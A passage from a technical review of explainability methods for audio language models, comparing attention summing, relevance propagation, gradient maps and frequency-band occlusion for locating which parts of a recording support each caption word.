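Grad-CAM++ replaces the simple average with one that weights positive gradients more heavily. LayerCAM leaves out the average and multiplies each hidden state by its own positive gradients, so its last-layer profile is zero at every audio position. This may be why Cascone and colleagues got flat LayerCAM profiles that scored zero on all their benchmarks. Li and colleagues got usable LayerCAM maps for images, so the result probably depends on the layer or score used. If Cascone and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, then one of the strongest methods compared with STAG was STAG's own timing signal without the smoothing.

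### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the token's score and distributes it backwards through the model, keeping the total roughly constant from layer to layer. Suppose a layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, and output $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$. Input $i$ then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If inputs of 2 and 1 have weights of 3 and −2, the output is 4. Starting with a relevance of 4, the rule assigns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second.

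Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the value vectors. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the weights to the queries and keys, so a position can receive relevance for attracting attention as well as for its content. Summing the relevance over each audio position's input vector gives the temporal profile.

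Relevance propagation has a structural advantage over projecting the last layer because it goes back through the early and middle layers, where audio states influenced the answer in the experiments that copied states between runs. But it is harder to apply. Li and colleagues had to replace some of the model's modules with versions that propagate relevance, and turn off the cache that avoids recomputing earlier keys and values.

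The table compares the profiles that follow from these formulas, ignoring differences in overall scale.

| Method | Can differ between words competing for the same place | Can differ between two occurrences of a word | Backward pass for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | yes | no | no |
| Raw attention, rollout | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | yes | no | yes, unless replaced by projection |
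| Gradient-weighted rollout | yes | yes | yes |
| AttnLRP, CP-LRP | yes | yes | yes |

### Summing attention over seconds

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, used attention to trace each sentence of a response to parts of a text, image, video or recording. For audio, they divided the clip into units of about one second. OmniTrace first averages the attention weights over all heads in the last third of the layers:

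$$a_t(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|\,H}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_t^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

Here $A_t^{(\ell,h)}(i)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ places on input position $i$ when the model predicts token $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of late layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, these are the last ten of 28. The score of a unit $U$ for a sentence $C$ is the total attention from the sentence's tokens to the unit's positions:

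$$\mathrm{score}(U, C) = \sum_{i \in U}\,\sum_{t \in C} a_t(i)$$

The same sum over a single token would give a profile for one word, but Yan and colleagues tested only sentences and whole responses.

A common alternative links each token to the one position with the most attention and counts these links as votes. This can miss evidence in sound and video, where one second occupies many positions. A second of audio in Qwen2.5-Omni has about 25 positions. If each has an attention weight of 0.004, their total is 0.1, but a single text token with a weight of 0.05 would still get the vote.

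Yan and colleagues measured this problem on video, using evidence marked by people. Ranking the seconds by vote count matched that evidence no better than chance, while ranking them by summed attention placed a marked second above an unmarked one about 60% of the time. When text positions could also receive votes, about 98% of the votes went to the question. For audio, the advantage of summing depends on the model. A variant that filtered the votes did about as well as summing on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen3-Omni-30B, but lost 86% of the effect on MiniCPM-o 4.5, which is from another model family.

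OmniTrace marks a second as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other seconds. This rule suits short sounds better than long ones. In the ten-second clip of the dog and the car, suppose the attention from the word "car" is spread equally over the eight seconds with the car, with none on the other two. Each of those eight seconds then scores only 1.29 times the average of the others, so OmniTrace would mark none of them. In practice, 14% of Qwen2.5-Omni's audio responses had no marked seconds. The ranking avoids this problem because it has no threshold.

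Yan and colleagues tested the rankings by hiding parts of the recording and scoring the original response under teacher forcing. They replaced each hidden second with silence at the clip's noise level, which kept every other sound in place. The drop is the fall in average log-probability per token. Lift is the drop from hiding a method's top-ranked seconds minus the drop from hiding the same number of random seconds. Subtracting the random drop matters because hiding any fifth of a clip tends to lower the log-probability somewhat.

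The final audio evaluation used 196 questions from MMAU whose answers depend on part of the clip. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with 20% of the clip's duration hidden. Sentence lift repeats the test for individual sentences. Specificity is the drop for the target sentence minus the average drop for the other sentences in the response.

| Method | Extra forward passes | Lift | Sentence lift | Specificity |
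|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between sentence and sound | 0 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| The model's own citations | 1 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.084 |
| OmniTrace with trained head weights | 0 | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.086 |
| Leave-one-out | 17 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| ContextCite | 28 | 0.099 | 0.139 | 0.119 |

Leave-one-out hides each second in turn and measures the drop. ContextCite hides random combinations of seconds and fits a linear model to the results. Both use the same silence and the same measure as the test, so Yan and colleagues treat them as a practical upper bound. OmniTrace reached 77% of leave-one-out's lift without the 17 extra passes that leave-one-out needs. This share was 67% with a tenth of the clip hidden and 89% with half hidden.

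Hiding the fifth of the audio that OmniTrace ranked highest lowered the typical token's probability by about 13%, roughly twice as much as hiding a random fifth. The effect looks small partly because the average includes tokens such as "the", which hardly depend on the recording. Filling the gaps with an average embedding instead of silence gave similar lifts, so the result does not depend on how the model reacts to silence.

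The choice of one-second units affects the result. When Yan and colleagues merged them into two-second units and again selected the top fifth of each clip, the selection overlapped the original by 53%. With four-second units, the overlap was 42%. Random rankings would overlap by about 15%. The responses were also step-by-step answers to multiple-choice questions, and the model's attention may be spread differently when it writes a caption without a question.

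The models' own citations were a weaker guide. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite a time span after each sentence, it gave a valid span in only 38% of its audio responses. Of the 120 audio responses with any time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Where the model did cite valid spans, hiding the audio chosen by OmniTrace had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same number of cited seconds. The gap was smaller for the other models. OmniTrace's spans had a lift of 0.098 against 0.064 for the cited spans on MiniCPM-o 4.5, and 0.152 against 0.127 on Qwen3-Omni-30B. Asking for citations also lowered MiniCPM-o's accuracy on the audio questions from 76.3% to 70.7%, whereas reading the attention weights leaves the response unchanged.

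### Attention to sounds that are not there

In a test of Audio Flamingo 3 on 495 captioned clips, Sun and colleagues found that attention to the audio was similar for invented and real events. They added up each event's attention over all audio positions in layers 15 to 22, where attention to the audio was high. If attention showed that a sound supported a word, it should have been lower for invented events.

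The total does not show where the attention falls. In the clip where the model's caption included a bleating goat that was not in the audio, attention fell on different positions for "goat baas" and "water flows". Sun and colleagues show this difference only through examples, so it is unclear how often it occurs.

They then examined what the states at those positions contained. Projecting the states directly onto the vocabulary often gave incoherent words, so they compared each audio state with the states that the same language model produces when it reads written captions, and retrieved the captions whose states matched most closely. In a check on recordings with known events, this method found a matching event for 59.0% of the sampled audio states in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared with 2.7% for silence. In the goat clip, the captions retrieved for "water flows" mentioned water, but those retrieved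 for "goat baas" described something other than a goat.

This contrast helped to detect invented events. On AudioSet Strong, Sun and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-Omni's named events by how likely they were to be invented. Ranking by attention gave an average precision of 0.44, ranking by the retrieved captions gave 0.61, and a random ranking gave 0.32. Attention was therefore somewhat informative, but much less so than the content of the attended positions. These figures may be optimistic, because Sun and colleagues selected the test clips after inspecting outcomes. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a low share of attention on the audio helped to identify Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers, but not MiniCPM-o's.

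Attention can faithfully explain why a model described an event that was not in the recording. Sun and colleagues silenced the ten positions that "goat baas" had attended to most, about 0.4 seconds of sound, and the model wrote a new caption without the goat. The model may well have mistaken that sound for a goat. If so, a map of the attended positions would correctly show what led to the error. The new caption also left out the water, which was real, so the silence may instead have disrupted the whole description.

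To limit such losses, Sun and colleagues protected the positions that mattered most for events they judged to be real, and silenced other positions that received attention from events they suspected were invented. On AudioSet Strong, this cut the invented share of Qwen2.5-Omni's events from 30.5% to 21.4% and raised the share of real events it covered from 35.5% to 38.6%. On the DCASE2019 household recordings, the invented share fell from 7.9% to 6.5%, but coverage also fell, from 59.7% to 54.7%.

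### Which heads and layers to use

Averaging all heads assumes that they are equally informative. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, 2026) looked for heads whose attention to audio predicts whether the model answers correctly. They studied Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and R1-AQA, a related model trained further on audio questions. Each has 1,024 heads. For every head, they measured the total attention from the end of the prompt to the audio, then correlated that total with correct answers on a separate set of questions.

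They called the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, audio specialists. A weighted sum of these heads' attention predicted correct answers better than the same sum over random heads. The specialists' sum was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer, which suggests that it reflects the model's use of the audio.

Glazer and colleagues then ran each question once with the recording and once with silence, took the difference between the models' internal states in the layers containing these heads, and added a multiple of it to the final state. Accuracy on 1,000 MMAU questions rose from 49.20% to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.50% to 69.40% for R1-AQA. When they used random heads to choose the layers, accuracy rose by only 2.2 and 2.0 points. The choice of layers clearly matters, but the method measures only how much attention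 goes to the audio, not whether the specialist heads attend to the right second.

OmniTrace's trained version tests the choice of heads more directly, because its weights predict the effect of hiding particular seconds. Training raised the audio lift from 0.077 to 0.081 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 0.136 to 0.169 on MiniCPM-o 4.5. In MiniCPM-o, about four fifths of the trained weight lay outside the late layers that the standard version uses. A fixed choice of layers may therefore work well on one model and miss much of the evidence in another.

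Using attention weights from the last layer alone lowered OmniTrace's audio lift in all three models, from 0.069 to 0.048 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 0.143 to 0.091 on MiniCPM-o and from 0.112 to 0.045 on Qwen3-Omni-30B. (The standard lifts for the first two differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run with different random seconds.) These results do not measure how much STAG loses by using the last layer, because STAG projects hidden states instead of using attention weights.

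OmniTrace uses late layers, and attention in the last 16 of Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers identified seconds that mattered. Fan and colleagues tested the same model with causal tracing, which copies internal states between runs to find where they affect the output. Copying the audio states in the late layers never restored a correct answer. These results could both hold if late heads attend to the same seconds that earlier layers have already used. Their attention would then be a good marker of the evidence even if little new information passed through it.

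### How attention can fail one test and pass another

In Cascone and colleagues' comparison, raw attention and rollout overlap annotated sound events by only a few per cent, and they leave almost all positions silent for words such as "the". Li and colleagues found the same pattern in images. OmniTrace also uses attention weights, but it passes a causal test. The results are compatible because the tests use a profile in different ways.

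Cascone and colleagues mark positions in each event's profile with an Otsu threshold, which splits the values into a high and a low group by maximising the variance between them. In an invented example, a ten-second clip has 250 audio positions, and a dog barks continuously for two seconds. Attention for "dog" has two sharp peaks in the first second of barking and is only slightly raised during the rest of the barking.

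| Part of the clip | Number of positions | Weight at each |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks within the barking | 2 | 0.100 |
| Rest of the barking | 48 | 0.002 |
| Rest of the clip | 200 | 0.001 |

The Otsu threshold falls between 0.002 and 0.100, so it marks only the two peaks, which cover two of the event's 50 positions, an overlap of 4%. A word such as "the", with weights near 0.001 throughout the clip, would stay below the threshold and count as silent. The profile would therefore score badly on events and almost perfectly on function words.

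Adding up the same weights by second gives 0.246 for the first second of barking, 0.050 for the next, and 0.025 for each of the other eight. The two seconds with the dog rank highest, so a test that hides the top fifth of the clip removes exactly those two seconds. An Otsu threshold on these totals marks the whole first second of barking, which raises the overlap from 4% to 50%. STAG's smoothing has a similar effect, because it widens narrow peaks before the threshold is applied.

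This explanation is an inference from the two procedures. Neither Cascone and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues ran both tests on the same audio attention profiles, and the two groups used different models and kinds of response. A direct check would sum raw attention over each second and then measure its overlap with the annotated events.

The low overlap could also come from peaks in the wrong place. In Yan and colleagues' video tests, OmniTrace ranked a second of video that people had marked as evidence above another second 64% of the time. But its highest-ranked second was marked as evidence in only 23.0% of cases, compared with 21.5% for a second chosen at random. If audio attention behaves the same way, its sharpest peaks may often fall outside the event, and summing would improve the ranking without making the top second reliable.

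Other methods can also score differently on agreement with people and on causal effect. On the same videos, leave-one-out ranked the seconds people had marked as evidence above other seconds only 55% of the time, but the seconds it selected for individual sentences had a larger causal effect than those OmniTrace selected.

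## Locating a word in frequency by removing bands

Attention, gradients and vocabulary projection locate a word only in time. To locate it in frequency, STAG removes bands from the recording, a procedure that Cascone and colleagues call frequency-band occlusion.

### The procedure

The method takes the recording, the prompt and the finished caption, and repeats the following steps for each band $b$.

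1. Compute the short-time Fourier transform of the waveform, which gives a coefficient $X[k,\tau]$ for every frequency $\nu_k$ and time frame $\tau$.
2. Set the coefficients in the band to zero in every frame and leave the others unchanged:

$$\widetilde{X}^{(b)}[k,\tau] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f_{b-1} \le \nu_k < f_b \\ X[k,\tau] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. Invert the transform to get a new waveform that lacks the band.
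4. Give the model this waveform with the original prompt and caption, and read off the probability of every caption token under teacher forcing.

If token $i$ had probability $p_i$ with the original recording and $p_i^{(b)}$ without band $b$, its spectral profile is

$$g_i[b] = \max\left(0,\; p_i - p_i^{(b)}\right)$$

Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.67 with the full recording, 0.40 without band 4 and 0.71 without band 1. Its profile is then 0.27 in band 4 and zero in band 1. Unlike vocabulary projection, this calculation needs only output probabilities. It also works with any audio encoder, because the model receives an ordinary waveform and computes its own spectrogram.

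STAG uses recordings with 16,000 samples a second, a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), a hop of 160 samples (10 milliseconds) and ten bands of equal width on the mel scale. By the mel formula given earlier, the upper limit of 8,000 hertz is 2,840 mels, so each band is 284 mels wide. Converting the band edges back to hertz with $f = 700(10^{m/2595} - 1)$ gives the bands below.

| Band | Lower edge (Hz) | Upper edge (Hz) | Width (Hz) |
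|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 201 | 201 |
| 2 | 201 | 459 | 258 |
| 3 | 459 | 791 | 332 |
| 4 | 791 | 1,218 | 427 |
| 5 | 1,218 | 1,768 | 550 |
| 6 | 1,768 | 2,475 | 707 |
| 7 | 2,475 | 3,385 | 910 |
| 8 | 3,385 | 4,556 | 1,171 |
| 9 | 4,556 | 6,062 | 1,506 |
| 10 | 6,062 | 8,000 | 1,938 |

The band edges depend on the version of the mel scale. Another common version, which is linear up to 1,000 hertz, would end the first band at 302 hertz instead of 201. In the clip of the dog and the car, most of the engine's energy is in bands 1 and 2 and most of the bark's is in bands 3 to 6, so the profiles of "car" and "dog" should differ clearly.

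The top band is almost ten times as wide as the bottom one. Bird calls at 6,500 and 7,500 hertz would be in the same band, so they could not be distinguished in the profile. *FLEXtime* (2024), a method that learns which frequency bands a classifier needs, also recommends progressively wider bands for audio because they resemble human hearing. Doubling the number of bands would double the number of passes, and each removal would tend to produce a smaller fall because it would take away less sound.

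At the lowest frequencies, the Fourier transform limits how precisely a word can be located. A 25-millisecond window with a commonly used shape spreads a steady tone over about 160 hertz. A hum at 200 hertz therefore lies partly in band 1 and partly in band 2, and removing either band leaves some of it behind.

The profile also stops at 8,000 hertz. *SpectralBridge* (2026), which adds higher frequencies to an existing audio language model, gives an example where these matter. In three training runs, a version limited to the lower frequencies mistook a clip of rain for pouring water or water drops. A version that also received the range from 8,000 to 16,000 hertz recognised the rain in all three runs. Replacing only this upper range with silence changed all three answers to pouring water. It is correct to leave these frequencies out of the profile for a model that never receives them, but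 a listener comparing the map with the original recording may hear evidence the model could not have used.

### Ten passes instead of thousands

A ten-second clip has 250 audio positions. Removing each of the ten bands separately at each position would take 10 × 250 = 2,500 passes, whereas removing each band from the whole clip takes ten. If each pass took 0.2 seconds, the first method would take more than eight minutes and the second would take two seconds. Both methods also need one pass with the original recording.

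The number of passes does not depend on the length of the caption, because teacher forcing gives the probabilities of all its tokens at once. It also does not grow with the length of the recording. A 30-second clip still needs ten passes, although each takes longer, while the grid would need 7,500.

Another drawback of a full grid is that each cell would cover only one band for 40 milliseconds, and removing so little of a long sound may hardly change the probability of any word. Removing a band throughout the clip has a larger effect but gives no information about time. STAG gets that information from the temporal profile, which it multiplies by the spectral one.

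### Differences, ratios and odds

STAG subtracts probabilities, so a word that was unlikely to begin with can never have a strong profile. A fall from 0.60 to 0.15 scores 0.45. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 scores only 0.018, even though it is a tenfold drop and the first is fourfold. Subtracting log-probabilities would rank the second fall higher, because the result depends on the ratio.

Words with very high probability raise a different problem, which log-probability does not solve. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens, $p/(1-p)$. The changes in the last two rows of the table reduce the odds by the same factor, about 55.

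| Change in probability | Difference | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.15 | 0.450 | 1.39 | 2.14 |
| 0.02 to 0.002 | 0.018 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| 0.50 to 0.018 | 0.482 | 3.32 | 4.00 |
| 0.999 to 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

A model can therefore lose a lot of evidence for a word it was almost certain of, and the spectral profile will barely show it. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024), which explains classifiers by removing frequencies, used the scores before they were converted into probabilities, because these reacted more strongly to changes in the input. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), a method for speech recognition and translation, instead used KL divergence to compare the whole probability distribution before and after each change.

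The plain difference in probability is useful for explaining what the model wrote because it gives little weight to large ratios between tiny probabilities. Those ratios could otherwise dominate the profile of a word the model had almost no reason to choose. But the plain difference makes the strength of a profile hard to compare between words. Cascone and colleagues switch to log-probability when they test the finished maps by deleting the marked sound.

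The cut at zero also hides bands that make a word less likely. If removing the engine's frequencies makes the bark easier to recognise, the probability of "dog" rises and STAG records zero, just as it would if the band had no effect on the word.

### Evidence repeated across bands

Many sounds repeat their pattern at several frequencies. A baby's cry with a fundamental of 450 hertz also has harmonics at 900, 1,350, 1,800 hertz and so on, which fall in bands 2, 4, 5 and 6. A model may recognise the cry from any few of these. The rhythm of footsteps or knocking can likewise be present in every band.

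Suppose a model gives "cries" a probability of 0.8 as long as either band 4 or band 5 is present, and 0.1 when both are missing. Removing either band alone doesn't lower the probability, so the profile is zero in both bands even though together they account for 0.7 of the probability. If the probability is instead 0.8 only when both bands are present, and 0.1 otherwise, removing either one lowers it by the full 0.7, and the profile counts the same evidence twice.

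In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) measured how much machine-fault detectors depend on single frequency bands. They used recordings of 14 types of machine and divided the range up to 8,000 hertz into five equal bands. They then trained and tested the detector with each band removed in turn. The table gives the average chance, in per cent, that the detector rates a faulty recording as more unusual than a normal one, where guessing would give 50%.

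| Band removed (Hz) | Development machines | Evaluation machines |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| 0–1,600 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| 1,600–3,200 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| 3,200–4,800 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| 4,800–6,400 | 70.9 | 66.9 |
| 6,400–8,000 | 76.8 | 69.0 |

Even the most damaging removal lowered the score by 10.5 of the 23.5 points above guessing, so much of the useful information must be in the other bands. For a few machines, including the bandsaw, no single removal made much difference. Removing the top band improved the result on the development machines, and STAG's cut at zero would hide this kind of effect. However, Buck and colleagues retrained the detector after each removal, so it could learn to rely on the remaining bands. STAG tests a fixed model, which cannot adapt, so removing a band might hurt its performance more.

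Buck and colleagues also compared the effect of removing a band with the relevance that four attribution methods gave it. Occlusion of small patches agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The three gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, reached 0.54, 0.53 and 0.40. They note that occlusion had an advantage because it works in the same way as the band removal it was tested against. The comparison is better evidence that gradients are a poor substitute for removing a band than that occlusion fully explains the model.

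Removing several bands together would reveal evidence that is repeated across bands. Brüsch and colleagues repeatedly remove a random half of the frequencies, then average the model's output over the runs in which each frequency was present. In the "cries" example, the average is 0.80 when band 4 is present and 0.625 when an irrelevant band is present, so band 4 stands out even though its value in STAG's profile is zero.

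They tested this on artificial signals whose class depended on which of four frequencies they contained. For a model trained on noisy signals, their method ranked the correct frequencies highest every time, while Integrated Gradients found 52.4% of them and layer-wise relevance propagation found 63.8%. Their method needed 3,000 passes per signal. STAG's ten bands have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing all of them would take fewer passes than a full grid over a ten-second clip. Removing every pair of bands would take 45 passes.

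The opposite test keeps one band and removes all the others. *A deep learning architecture for temporal sleep stage classification* (2017) applied this test to recordings of sleepers' brain activity and found that the network linked low frequencies to the sleep stages in which slow waves occur. For the baby's cry, keeping only band 4 would leave the probability at 0.8. However, a recording reduced to one band is even less natural than one missing a single band.

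### Words the text already predicts

Under teacher forcing, spectral profiles are also weaker for words that the earlier caption text makes likely, as "A dog" does for "barks". In "A baby cries", removing a band might lower the probability of "baby" from 0.50 to 0.10 but that of "cries" only from 0.90 to 0.88. The same happens within a word split into several tokens, because the first token often makes the rest almost certain.

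A model can stick with the caption it chose from text alone after it is given the audio, even when its text-only choices are barely better than guesses. When the captions in *Don't CLAP* differed in which instrument entered first, Qwen2-Audio chose correctly from the text alone 57.3% of the time. With the music, it chose correctly in 92% of the pairs where its text-only choice had been right, but in only 38% of those where it had been wrong.

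The text a model has already written does not always determine the rest of its output, however. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) tested a model on 200 questions that required audio, having it continue from the first quarter, third or half of its own written reasoning, with or without the recording. Longer openings supplied more useful information, but the recording still helped even when the model had half of its original response. These responses were much longer than a caption, and their later steps may have drawn on details of the sound that the opening had not mentioned.

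### Side effects of removing a band

Removing a band from the whole clip also removes every other sound in that band. If "dog" becomes less likely without band 7, the cause may be the loss of part of the bark, or of birdsong that suggested a park where dogs are common. Both are real influences on the word, but a reader of the map would probably assume the first. Removing the band only between 3.0 and 3.4 seconds, when the dog barks, would help separate them, but would take ten more passes for each event.

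The filtered recording may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Low-quality recordings often lack high frequencies, so a clip without band 10 is fairly ordinary, but a clip with perfect silence between 1,768 and 2,475 hertz and normal sound on either side is unusual. The model may respond to the gap itself, in which case the fall in probability would overstate the importance of the missing sound. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes the same risk for images, where altered inputs can trigger nonsensical outputs.

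The effect of removing a band depends partly on what replaces it. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, studied a network that detects singing. They divided each spectrogram into ten segments, by time or by frequency, and replaced random combinations of segments with zeros, the lowest value in a dataset or in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, or noise. For one excerpt with singing, the three most influential frequency segments were 2, 4 and 8 when they used zeros, but 7, 6 and 1 when they used noise. In tests on 1,800 excerpts, the explanations also changed with the replacement.

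To find out which filling worked best, they made 656 excerpts with singing in three of ten time segments. The table gives the share of excerpts in which the explanation picked out those segments, with the rates expected from random picks added for comparison.

| Filling | All three correct (%) | At least two correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the excerpt | 34 | 83.7 |
| Zero | 23.9 | 80.8 |
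| Noise | 18.4 | 80.0 |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2 | 62.7 |
| Random picks | 0.8 | 18.3 |

The numbers in such a spectrogram are logarithms of energy, rescaled around an average, so a zero does not mean silence, and filling with zeros can even make quiet parts louder. STAG does produce silence, because it sets the Fourier coefficients to zero before the model takes any logarithm. Its removal is therefore most like filling with the lowest value, which performed worst in the accuracy test. That test filled in segments of time, not frequency bands, and used a much smaller network, so the ranking may not carry over to audio language models. The ranking is still a good reason to repeat STAG's measurement with a different filling, such as noise at the band's average level, and to trust a band more if both fillings give similar results.

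Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts removed. Fucci and colleagues fill gaps with the average value because their speech models were trained on inputs with such gaps. For text classifiers, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this kind of training, which made the models much more robust to later removals. Retraining an audio model this way might give more reliable profiles, but those profiles would describe the retrained model, which may use the sound differently from the original.

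### Reading a near-zero profile

A spectral profile close to zero in every band can mean that the sound did not support the word, that several bands carried the same support, or that the earlier text had already determined the word. Scoring the caption once without any audio separates the second case from the other two. If the word's probability drops sharply even though removing any single band had little effect, the model used evidence that is repeated across bands. If the probability hardly changes, the sound added little to what the text supplied.

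That second result is probably common for some kinds of material. On the sound questions in the MMAU-Pro benchmark, Foo and colleagues found an average accuracy of 44.5% with the recordings and 41.6% without them.

To separate the remaining two explanations, an experimenter can replace "A baby" with a neutral opening such as "Something" and score "cries" again with and without the audio. If the sound now makes a clear difference, the model can detect the cry, and the word "baby" had hidden the sound's effect. The table shows the three patterns with invented probabilities.

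| Word and text before it | Largest fall from one band | With audio | Without audio | Neutral text, with audio | Neutral text, without audio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" after "A dog barks and" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no support from the sound |
| "cries" after "A baby" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.02 | settled by the text |
| "siren" after "A" | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | support repeated across bands |

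A caption request with no recording is itself an unusual input. Averaging over several unrelated clips of the same length would give a second baseline, but a clip containing the sound being tested would spoil it. For a word like "siren", removing pairs of bands and then larger groups would show which bands contain the repeated evidence.

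## Finer perturbations of the spectrogram and the speech signal

Removing small regions of the spectrogram can show that a word depended on one frequency at one moment and on another a second later, which removing a band from the whole clip cannot show. However, it takes many more passes through the model. SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation), the speech method by Fucci and colleagues, takes this approach and is the closest precursor to STAG. For every token in a transcript or translation, SPES produces one map over time and frequency and another over the preceding tokens.

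### How SPES builds a map

Fucci and colleagues trained one model to transcribe English speech and two to translate it into German and Spanish. The models take a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and 100 frames a second, so each second of speech has 8,000 cells. SPES maps a token in four steps.

1. Group neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, using a clustering algorithm made for images. At 500 patches a second, the average patch has 16 cells. SPES also makes patches at 400 and 600 a second, and stops adding patches once a recording passes 7.5 seconds (5 for translation).
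2. Mask about half of the patches at random by setting their cells to the recording's average energy.
3. Give the model the masked spectrogram with the original text up to the token, and measure how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved.
4. Repeat the masking 20,000 times, and give each cell the average movement over the runs that masked it.

SPES measures the movement by KL divergence. If $P(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $P_n(v)$ is its probability in run $n$, the impact of the run is

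$$r_n = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P_n(v)}$$

Let $M_n[t,f]$ be 0 if run $n$ masks the cell at time $t$ and frequency $f$, and 1 otherwise. The relevance of the cell is then

$$S[t,f] = \frac{\sum_n r_n\,(1 - M_n[t,f])}{\sum_n (1 - M_n[t,f])}$$

Suppose four runs have impacts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. A cell masked in the first two runs gets 0.8, and a cell masked in the last two gets 0.1. Because each run masks many patches at once, SPES can also find evidence repeated across bands.

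KL divergence also captures changes that do not affect the token's own probability. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "car" 0.4 and "man" 0.1, and a mask swaps the last two probabilities, the probability of "dog" stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.42. A SPES map therefore reflects the model's whole probability distribution at that point in the text, so tokens competing for the same place would share a map. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends SPES to explain why a model chose one word instead of another, by scoring how the two words' probabilities change relative to each other.

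SPES makes the second map by replacing random earlier tokens with zero vectors in 2,000 further runs. Some of the patterns make linguistic sense. The sound maps for "years" were scattered, and Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model often predicts this word from a number just before it. STAG doesn't map the influence of earlier tokens, so it cannot show that "barks" came mostly from "A dog".

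Fucci and colleagues standardise the sound and text maps separately to the same mean and spread, then rescale them together so that readers can compare the influence of sound and text. Because of the first step, multiplying every text score by ten would leave the final maps unchanged, so they cannot show whether sound or text had more influence overall.

### Deletion scores and a phonetic check

To test the maps, Fucci and colleagues combined each sentence's token maps into one. They then removed cells in steps of 5%, starting with the most relevant, and measured the word error rate, capped at 100%, after each step. If a map ranks the right cells first, the error rate rises early and stays high. The deletion score is the area under the curve of error rate against the share of cells removed, so a higher score is better for recognition. For translation they measured quality instead of errors,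 so a lower score is better.

Fucci and colleagues compared SPES with masking single cells and with Bubble Noise, an earlier method that covers the spectrogram with noise except in randomly placed ellipses. The original version of Bubble Noise records whether each word changes and correlates the changes with the noise. They added KL divergence and a map of earlier tokens to it. Their ellipses were about 0.43 seconds wide and 31 bands high.

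| Method | Maskings of the sound | Recognition (higher is better) | Translation into German (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 20,000 | 71.39 | 8.79 |
| Bubble Noise | 1,000 | 65.02 | 10.85 |
| SPES | 20,000 | 92.54 | 2.34 |
| SPES with a regular grid of patches | 20,000 | 90.73 | 2.84 |
| SPES with probability difference | 20,000 | 87.44 | 4.76 |
| SPES, fine patches | 1,000 | 75.22 | 6.84 |
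| SPES, coarse patches | 1,000 | 79.71 | 5.14 |

Bubble Noise had far fewer runs than SPES in the main comparison, but SPES also did better with 1,000 runs. The test still favours SPES somewhat, because it removes cells by filling them the same way SPES does, while Bubble Noise uses noise.

Replacing KL divergence with the plain difference in probability, which STAG uses, did more harm than replacing the shaped patches with a grid. This suggests STAG might also gain from KL divergence. But the test counts any damage to the sentence, so it favors a measure that responds to any change in the model's predictions. It does not check whether the map for one word differs correctly from the map for the next.

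Comparing "so" and "no", which share a vowel but begin with very different consonants, gives some evidence about single words. Fucci and colleagues averaged the maps of 143 occurrences of "so" and 46 of "no". Both averages had peaks near 500 and 1,200 hertz, as expected for the vowel. Relevance for "so" was also high above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy, and "no" had a peak near 300 hertz, where the murmur of an "n" lies. STAG's ten bands could separate these two consonants but not show the vowel's narrow peaks.

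The same group later used SPES to test attention as an explanation in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025). They reduced SPES maps to profiles over time and compared them with attention in speech models of 125 to 878 million parameters. Attention captured only about half of the relevance in the input. When they masked the encoder's output instead, which removed the effect of mixing inside the encoder, attention captured 52–75% at best. Some of the gap may come from errors in the SPES maps, which are estimates.

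### What STAG is first to do

Cascone and colleagues claim to be first only for free-form captions by audio language models. SPES, which they do not cite, had already made token-level maps over time and frequency for transcripts and translations.

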